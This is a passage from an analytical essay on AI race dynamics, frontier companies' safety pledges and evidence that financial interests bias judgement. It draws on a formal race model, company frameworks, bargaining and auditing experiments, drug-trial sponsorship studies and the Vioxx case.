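Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

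Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 is equally happy whoever succeeds, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows how capable either team is, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. It also takes on a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, so it loses 0.005 on average. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the first AI causes a disaster half the time. Winning is then worth half as much, and the gain from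 a further cut no longer exceeds the loss. Both teams would have done better if both had kept complete safety, but neither could gain by doing so alone.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

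| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger. Extra teams also increase it, except when the race depends mostly on skill and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because teams cut safety when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close.

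In this model, a conflict of interest would change the enmity term, *e*. A founder with billions in one company's shares loses a great deal when a rival succeeds, even if it does so safely, so his *e* is high. If every decision-maker were indifferent to who won, *e* would be 0, and the formula would give complete safety for any number of teams.

### When knowing about rivals helps

The finding about knowledge has not held up in later models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to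 about 4 per cent.

Most of these inputs are assumptions, and Gan took several from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also infers the strength of the rivalry from the assumed speed. At that speed, one more month of delay would cut the total hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that chance is small) by 0.083. A company that did not care about beating the others would take the extra month for a cut of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the contest for first place. If companies would race more slowly than Gan assumes, they must care less about winning than the model implies.

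The 69-month pace is the one that would suit the companies themselves, because Gan left customers' gains and the public's losses out of the calculation. On these numbers, a binding rule would benefit the companies' owners even if they cared about nobody else.

In Gan's model, if every company published its technical findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan also reports a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. The teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level only once, so they can use what they know only to judge how close the race is. Real companies release model after model and can respond to one another, so a company that sees its rival slowing down has less reason to hurry. But real publication would fall short of Gan's ideal,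 because companies publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### Rivals in the written policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed that last condition, none could lower its safeguards below a rival's. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it is now rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

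Google DeepMind was vaguer, saying in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. A model that can do no more than a rival's public model enables nothing uniquely, so a rival's release could in principle bring Meta's model back below the threshold without any change to the model. Meta has since replaced that document.

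A rival's conduct cannot change whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, but it can matter when deciding what to do about that danger. If a capable model is already on sale without safeguards, withholding a second one protects people less. So rivalry can be a legitimate reason to release a model that has crossed a threshold, but never a reason to find that it has not crossed. OpenAI kept the two questions separate by measuring a model's help against the tools of 2021, which no rival's release can change, while Meta's wording did not separate them.

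In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pledge was never quite unconditional. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since its own model would then add little to the risk. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the change, Anthropic replaced it with non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports, and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

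The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and also saw a material risk of catastrophe. The first condition has some logic, since a company in second place can't slow the frontier by stopping. But it means Anthropic's leaders must decide whether they are far enough ahead to stop, as well as whether the model is dangerous, and they have a financial interest in both answers. Anthropic made the change in the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing does not show that investors asked for the change, and Kaplan's reason for it would have made sense without the fundraising.

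### The argument for staying in the lead

Kaplan's reason is a version of an argument that people at several AI companies have made. They say that someone will build very powerful AI whatever their own companies do, and that the world will be safer if a careful developer builds it first. They argue that if a careful developer stops, a careless one will just take the lead.

The argument holds only if at least four things are true. The rival must really be less careful. It must be close enough behind to take the lead if the careful company pauses. The careful company must use its lead to make the outcome safer. And the rival must carry on much as before if the careful company stops.

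AI companies are badly placed to judge whether their rivals are careful. Altman told a New York Times conference in November that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and TheWrap reported that he added, "I think they also don't really know what we're doing". Outside evaluators with access to several companies could compare them better, but they see only what each company shows them. The belief that a rival is careless has also tended to lead people to start new companies. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI after he too fell out with OpenAI. Even if each group was sincere, it added a team to the race. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to four would raise the risk from 50 to 75 per cent.

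The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead of the others for long. A company four months ahead of its careless rivals can pause for four weeks and still be ahead. If the three companies keep overtaking one another, the careful one is often behind even without pausing.

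Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing erodes the advantage of having a careful company in the lead. Companies that hurry give safety researchers less time to study models at each level of capability, and fierce competition draws staff and computing power away from safety work. If a leading company uses none of its lead for safety, having it in front is little better than having a careless company there.

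A case that Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate shows why the fourth fact matters. Suppose *µ* = 1 and neither of their two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, but one team has no enmity and wants only to avoid a disaster. Its rival will stay at a safety level of 0.5 whatever happens. If the careful team drops out, the rival wins and the risk is 50 per cent. If the careful team competes with complete safety, the risk is about 44 per cent. Its best choice is to cut its safety to about 0.83, which lowers the risk to about 43 per cent. So the careful team is right to compete, but it has reason to give up only a little safety, and doing so lowers the risk by only about one percentage point.

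Suppose that the rival is careless only because it badly wants to win (*e* = 1), and that it adjusts to what the careful team does. Insisting on complete safety slows the careful team, so the rival can win more often while being safer itself. Its best safety level is then about 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12 per cent. If the careful team drops out, the rival has nobody left to beat and no reason to cut safety. The argument for staying in the lead therefore depends on why the rival is careless. A rival that does not believe in the danger will stay careless when others stop, but one that cuts corners to keep up may not. The effect is much weaker with several other competitors. In the table's third row, if one team of five left, the risk would fall only from 80 to 75 per cent. Gan reached a similar result for three companies, where one company's restraint leads the others to slow only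 partway.

The LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disputes the argument partly on these grounds, calling it "fundamentally wrong" because it ignores many effects that a pause by one company might have. A leading company that stopped selling its best model out of fear would signal that fear to governments and rivals more convincingly than an essay could. Nobody knows how they would respond, because no leading company has done this for long enough to find out.

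A small error in judging these facts can reverse the decision. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and that a pause would halve it, but that the risk becomes 20 per cent if the pause lets a careless rival take the lead. The pause lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. An executive who puts that chance at 25 per cent should therefore pause, but one who puts it at 40 per cent should not. The people concerned take risks of this size seriously. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

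A chief executive's conflict of interest does not make the argument about rivals false, and people who run AI companies may understand the race better than their critics do. But listeners depend on them for most of the evidence. The executives know how far ahead they are, and they choose which signs of a rival's carelessness to mention. An argument that always favours releasing also needs more support than one that sometimes favours stopping.

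One test of a company's sincerity is whether it would accept the same reasoning when someone else is the careful leader. OpenAI accepted it in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It has never announced that a rival met that description. The argument also justifies only as much speed as a company needs to stay ahead, so a company that relies on it should be able to say how large a lead would be enough.

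### Calls to slow down together

If no AI company can safely stop alone, companies could agree to stop together. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which its policy head, Marina Favaro, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark compared arranging a joint pause to negotiating nuclear treaties, and conceded that companies can hide training runs more easily than states can hide missile silos. According to 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a conference on the day the essay was published that the stock market was well suited to paying for the training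 of AI models.

Dario Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies coordinate on the speed of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the third of his three steps, bringing in outside evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. He told Fortune that month that AI companies need common standards for development and testing, and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete. In November he said that the next four years would go very badly if companies treated them like the last four.

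Anthropic's position did not change when it filed to sell shares, only weeks after the essay, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) noted. It told investors that it would not slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry joined in. According to Yeni Şafak, it also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. Over 80 per cent of its revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI.

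A chief executive can promise to slow down if every rival does without giving anything up until that happens. Someone who sincerely believed the argument for staying in the lead would make the same promise, so it is weak evidence of motive. The company's spending on verification would be better evidence, because the condition can never be met without a way to check that rivals have slowed down.

Coordinated slowing could benefit the companies that call for it, which is the careful-leader argument's problem in reverse. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July. An agreement to release models less often would ease some of that competition for the leaders, and a rule binding everyone could make it harder for newcomers to catch up. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation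 for its own advantage. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, for good reason, so a legitimate slowdown would probably need a government to set or approve its terms.

In September, six of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not cover how fast they develop AI. Gan calculates that such audits could lower the risk through better safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from getting ahead. Even if all three companies in Gan's model had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

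## How strongly do financial interests bend judgement where it has been measured?

A large shareholding or a close rival can distort a threshold determination only if people's interests affect how they interpret evidence. Nobody has measured this effect in the chief executive of an AI company. Researchers have measured it in students, auditors, managers and drug companies, and in most of these groups they found a moderate bias towards the answer that suited them. There is much less evidence on whether the bias grows with the amount of money at stake.

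### One lawsuit, read from two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the file from a Texas lawsuit. One person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages and knew that the other had too. Each then guessed how much a real judge had awarded on the same file, and earned a small bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle, paying legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they didn't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

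The only difference between the two groups was that half the pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and the other half after reading it and making their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). When people knew their sides first, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 above the drivers', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In the other group, the gap was about $6,900, which could be chance, and 6 per cent failed to settle.

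Both groups bargained under the same rules, so the difference came from whether people knew their own interest while they were reading. People who already want one answer seem to give more weight to the facts that support it, while people who read first form a view that a later interest doesn't easily shift. A chief executive always reads with an interest, because they know before opening the test results which answer would let the company sell the model.

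*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment on computers, with results largely in line with the original. A weakness is that the stakes came to a few dollars and the players were not lawyers. But experienced negotiators do something similar. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to choose, as a fair comparison, nearby districts whose salaries suited its own case, and strikes were more common where the two sides' choices differed more. This was a survey, so some negotiators may have been bluffing.

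Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tested a way to shrink the gap. They repeated the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Students may have taken the request as a hint to be modest, and with only 49 pairs the size of the improvement is uncertain. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

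### Paid to take a side, then asked for the truth

People who guess a judge's award just before bargaining might be persuading themselves to take a tough position. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined more directly whether someone can take a client's side in public and then give an honest private opinion.

The first participants were 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those in the company's role approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those in the investor's role. The effect is not large, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the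 same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. Still, the effect appeared when no money was at stake and the auditors had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had more reason than most to be careful.

In the second experiment, Moore and his co-authors recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company, half as buyers and sellers and half as paid agents. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter saw. They could earn $3 by coming within $3 million of the figure set by eight accounting and finance professors. The professors' figure was $14 million, while the sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

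Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped for repeat business that the client could award. The payment scheme did not significantly affect their private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from helping their client, gave valuations that favoured the client. In a third experiment all the agents received a flat fee, and the gap in valuations remained ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Getting to know the client made no clear difference.

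This could mean that a salaried chief executive with no shares would misread a borderline result about as badly as a founder with billions, but the evidence for that is weak. Each combination of side and pay scheme had only about nine agents, so the experiment could have missed all but a very large effect of pay. The agents paid by results earned 50 cents for each $1 million on the price, so a $4 million improvement was worth only $2 to them. A few dollars may matter less than loyalty to a client, but we can't infer much from that about what happens when a delay costs someone hundreds of millions.

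Larger experiments have since shown that money can bend beliefs. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia, in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), studied more than 9,000 participants, many of them advisers who could earn a commission for recommending a particular option. Advisers could choose whether to learn about the commission before or after judging quality. About 30 per cent of participants chose to judge quality first, which made it harder to fool themselves, while over 40 per cent chose to learn about the commission first, which made it easier. So some people see the danger and will protect themselves from it if they can.

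Other findings of this type have not held up in later experiments. In a game devised by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2015), one player could take money from another, who might secretly have accepted a bribe at the first player's expense. Players who could take more were more likely to believe that their partner was corrupt, which gave them an excuse to take it. A later experiment used a close variation of the game, with enough participants to detect an effect of the original size, and found no sign of such self-serving beliefs. Self-serving bias (the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's interests) is common in experiments, but it doesn't appear everywhere theory predicts it.

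### Sincere error and deliberate concealment

The sellers' agents told both sides that the seller should accept no less than $16.2 million and that the buyer should consider paying up to $20 million. When offered money for accuracy, they privately gave a figure of $17.6 million. Because this was consistent with their public advice, they seem to have believed what they had been saying.

The agents also underestimated how far off they were. In the second experiment, they rated their role's influence on their private figure at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they knew it had some effect. But the sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, when both groups were roughly $3 million to $4 million away from the professors' valuation. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that they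 were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25 per cent were.

These experiments suggest roughly the following process. When people who hope for one answer read mixed evidence, the supporting facts come to mind easily, and they look harder for flaws in the others. They end up with more favourable arguments, which they have also rehearsed better, so they reach a favourable judgement. That judgement feels objective because each fact behind it is real. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call a slow version of this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them.

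When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone whose judgement was bent by a financial interest would find good reasons to discount an alarming test but would not look for equally good reasons to discount a reassuring one. Anthropic had sensible reasons for discounting Mythos 5's strong results, but it would take a reviewer who didn't care about the outcome to decide whether the company examined its reassuring results as sceptically.

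In deliberate concealment, by contrast, the executive believes that the model has probably crossed the threshold, says that it has not, and hides or withholds the tests. A leaked memo or a court order can then reveal that people inside the company believed something different from what it published, as happened with some drug companies. The threat of prison may also deter concealment. Sincere bias leaves no such discrepancy, because the private memo is as optimistic as the public report. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman doubt that harsher penalties help much against sincere bias, since people who feel objective don't think the penalties apply to them. They add that the incentive to please a client is immediate, while punishment is distant and unlikely.

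In a single company, a manager who wants good news may never ask for the test most likely to produce bad news, and the chief executive may then sincerely believe an incomplete report.

### Option pay, earnings forecasts and injuries

Laboratory studies can distinguish sincere error from lying, but they involve only small sums of money. Studies of real managers involve large sums and real injuries, but they usually can't establish what anyone believed or what caused the outcomes.

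Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, compared chief executives' pay with how often their companies recalled products. According to Consumer Law & Policy Blog, they studied two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely and measured the share of each chief executive's pay that came as stock options, averaged over two years. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. Wowak and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided payoff of options, which they argue makes chief executives less cautious.

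The main weakness of this evidence is that boards do not grant options at random. Gilroy (2015) notes in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards use options to push cautious executives towards bolder projects. A board that wants bold projects may also launch riskier products or hire a more reckless chief executive, and either would lead to more recalls even without the options. The link between options and recalls was also weaker under founders and long-serving chief executives, a group that includes Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk.

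The study did not test ordinary shares, so it can't settle whether founders' shareholdings make them careful. The closest finding on ownership is reassuring. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) that injury rates fell by about 11 to 15 per cent after private equity firms bought listed American companies. Buyouts usually concentrate ownership and give managers a larger stake, but they also free managers from quarterly pressure, which may be the real reason injuries fell. The finding also may not apply to AI companies, because injured workers cost their employer money in a way that the victims of a misused AI model might not.

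Pressure to meet profit forecasts does seem to hurt employees. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used 14 years of workplace records collected by the federal safety regulator to compare companies that met or only just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group, which probably includes many companies that strained to reach the forecast, had 10 to 15 per cent more injuries and illnesses. These companies also gave employees more work and cut discretionary spending unusually hard. Managers have strong reasons to strain, because investors punish small misses. eBay's shares once fell 22 per cent when it missed a forecast by a penny (Caskey and Ozel, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

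A sudden rush of orders could also leave a company with tired workers and profits close to the forecast, without any decision to sacrifice safety. But Ozel thinks managers are making a choice. He told the University of Texas at Dallas that they weigh what is best for investors and "sometimes they might decide to risk injuries" (*Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017)). If he is right, the study is about a knowing trade-off rather than the sincere misreading that the laboratory experiments found.

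### Company-funded trials and year-end approvals

Drug research is a closer parallel to a threshold determination, because a company pays for tests of its own product and has a large interest in the result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device trials by funder. Trials funded by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to have results showing that the product worked. If 60 of every 100 independent trials were favourable, about 76 of every 100 company trials would be. Company trials were also about a third more likely to have favourable conclusions, and those conclusions agreed with the trials' results less often.

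The company trials did about as well as independent ones on the usual checklist of flaws, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias must enter somewhere the checklist does not cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possible places, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and chooses what to publish. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival and still report every number accurately.

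An innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. The evidence on harm, which matters most for AI, is also thin. Only four papers allowed a comparison of how often trials reported favourable safety results, and the estimate was so imprecise that company trials could have been anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report them. Another 19 papers on the size of the benefits were too different from one another to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

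Pressures other than money also affect drug safety. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined approvals by regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 per cent of them, more than twice the 8.3 per cent expected from an even spread over the year. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more serious side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. The officials had no bonus or quota to meet, and Cohen, Gurun and Li think they were trying to finish pending work by a date that felt like a deadline.

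An earlier study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found much the same with formal deadlines. Drugs that the American regulator approved just before its deadline later had more withdrawals and severe warnings. In both studies, difficult applications might take longer and so end up at the deadline more often. Those drugs would then have turned out worse whenever the regulator decided. The most rushed drugs did worst, which makes haste a more likely cause but does not rule out this explanation.

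### The sizes side by side

| Study | Comparison | Random assignment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* | 94 pairs; side known before or after reading | Yes | Gap between the two sides' guesses: $18,600 against $6,900 |
| Babcock and colleagues (1997) | 49 pairs; without or with a list of own weaknesses | Yes | Gap: $21,800 against $4,700 |
| Moore and colleagues (2010), auditors | 130 auditors; hired by the company or by an investor | Yes | Approved the accounts: 29% against 21% |
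| Moore and colleagues (2010), agents | 56 agents; working for the seller or the buyer | Yes | Private valuation: $17.6m against $9.8m (professors: $14m) |
| Wowak and colleagues | More or less of the chief executive's pay in options | No | More recalls with more options |
| Caskey and Ozel | Profits just at the forecast or well away from it | No | 10–15% more injuries |
| Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw | After or before a buyout | No | 11–15% fewer injuries |
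| Cohen and colleagues | Drugs approved just before informal deadlines or at other times | No | More hospitalisations and deaths |
| Lundh and colleagues | Trials paid for by the manufacturer or by others | No | 27% more likely to find that the product works |

These figures measure different things, so a bigger number in one row doesn't mean a bigger bias. The experiments show most clearly that a financial interest skews judgement, but they involve the smallest stakes. In the studies with the largest stakes, something else might explain the result.

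### What carries over to a threshold determination

The laboratory mechanism is the most likely to carry over to AI executives. Tests of a frontier model, like the lawsuit, give mixed evidence to someone who already knows which answer would help them. The lawsuit players learned the judge's figure at the end, whereas an executive who wrongly clears a model may never find out, and so gets little practice at correcting the error. The size of the laboratory effect is harder to transfer. In the earlier example, the most conflicted decider saw half the true probability and acted only once the true probability reached 47 per cent. The buyers' agents, who wanted a low figure, valued the company at about 70 per cent of the professors' figure. If the decider saw 70 per cent of the true probability instead of half, the cut-off would be about 33 per cent. For someone with no other distortion, the same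 misreading would only raise the cut-off from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

The 70 per cent is only a rough guide, because a company's value is not a probability. If it is roughly right, misreading alone would change few decisions. Most of the harm from misreading would come from multiplying the effect of caring too little about other people's losses.

The distortion could grow as a report moves up a company. If a tester, a safety lead and a chief executive each reduced the estimate they received to 70 per cent of its value, the final figure would be about a third of the original. Internal review does not necessarily stop this. In the second experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, the agents could endorse their client's valuation or suggest changes, and in each payment group most of those who suggested changes wanted a more extreme figure. Their job was to advise the client, which is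 different from a safety team's job, but the difference is smaller when the whole safety team owns shares in the company.

The auditors are the closest professional comparison, since they apply loosely worded rules to a claim that someone else wants approved. Their judgements shifted by eight percentage points even though the client was imaginary. A chief executive has a real company and often a real fortune at stake, which suggests a larger effect. But no auditor in the experiment had to consider that a mistake might kill thousands of people, and fear of that could make an executive more careful than any participant in these studies.

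The review of drug trials is probably better evidence about testing than about the final decision. Like a drug company, an AI company writes its own questions, chooses its own tests and decides how to report them, so an outsider might find every test in a system card competently done and still get a biased picture. This comparison has limits too, because drug companies must convince a regulator, and most of the evidence concerns whether drugs work, not whether they are dangerous.

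The studies of managers apply less well to AI companies. Hardly any of Anthropic's option-holders have the lopsided incentive that worried Wowak and colleagues, because the share price is already far above their exercise prices. The injuries in Caskey and Ozel's study were associated with overwork and spending cuts, which have no direct equivalent in a judgement about a model's abilities. But a listed company could shorten its safety testing to launch a model in the current quarter, and Anthropic has had quarterly forecasts to meet since November 2026.

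The regulators who rushed year-end approvals had no financial interest, so those results apply even to people without one. If a launch date, a funding round or the end of a quarter sets the deadline for judging a model, the judgement may be worse whoever makes it. Researchers could check whether AI companies clear their borderline models just before such dates, as Cohen and colleagues did for drugs, but the companies have so far published far too few borderline decisions for such a study.

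## What did sales revenue do to safety warnings about Vioxx and OxyContin?

Merck had unclear evidence that its arthritis painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, and for more than four years it preferred the interpretation that let it keep selling the drug. Purdue Pharma told doctors that its opioid OxyContin was hard to abuse, and later pleaded guilty to misleading them. Patients and governments sued both companies, and the courts made them hand over internal memos and data, so outsiders can compare what people inside each company knew with what the company told doctors. Nobody can yet make that comparison for an AI company's decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

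### A trial with too many heart attacks

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 eases pain, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2. But COX-2 also helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which prevents clots, so blocking COX-2 alone might make clots more likely.

Some of Merck's scientists worried early on that Vioxx might harm the heart. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, in which Vioxx roughly halved the breakdown products of prostacyclin in healthy volunteers' urine. Internal emails show that Merck officials wanted the academics who wrote up the study to soften their interpretation. The academics had written that Vioxx decreased the body's production of prostacyclin. At Merck's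 request, they wrote instead that COX-2 "may play a role" in producing it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. In a published response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer pointed out that, by the time of approval, Merck had run about 60 trials with some 10,000 patients and found no statistically significant excess of heart attacks or strokes. Krumholz and his co-authors replied that the FDA's reviewers had thought those trials too small and too short to detect one.

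Merck then ran a larger trial, called VIGOR, to find out whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach damage, but 20 of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Since no patients took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it.

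Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx did no harm. This was plausible, because naproxen also makes blood less likely to clot. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to account for the whole gap. Aspirin prevented 44 per cent of first heart attacks in the Physicians' Health Study, a large American trial that ended in the late 1980s, and has usually prevented a smaller share in later trials. If naproxen had worked as well as aspirin did in that study and Vioxx had no effect, a split in heart attacks at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would have occurred by chance about one time in 29. The evidence did not rule out Merck's explanation, but a disinterested reader would have thought Vioxx was probably causing at least some of the extra heart attacks.

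### The three missing heart attacks

In November 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published the VIGOR trial of Vioxx, using figures based on 17 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients instead of 20. Five years later the journal's editors published a warning about the article, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). They cited a July 2000 memo, obtained by subpoena, as evidence that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three heart attacks at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions. The editors also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

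Leaving out three heart attacks had a modest effect on the overall comparison. Vioxx patients had 4.25 times the heart attack risk of naproxen patients without the three, and 5 times the risk with them. If naproxen were as good as aspirin at its best, a split of 17 to 4 would have come up about one time in 13, and a split of 20 to 4 about one time in 29. The omission mattered more for a second claim in the article, that the extra risk was confined to patients whose history of heart disease meant they should already have been taking aspirin. All three missing heart attacks were in the other, lower-risk patients, who made up most of the potential customers for Vioxx. Adding the three changed the count in that group from 9 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen to 12 and 4.

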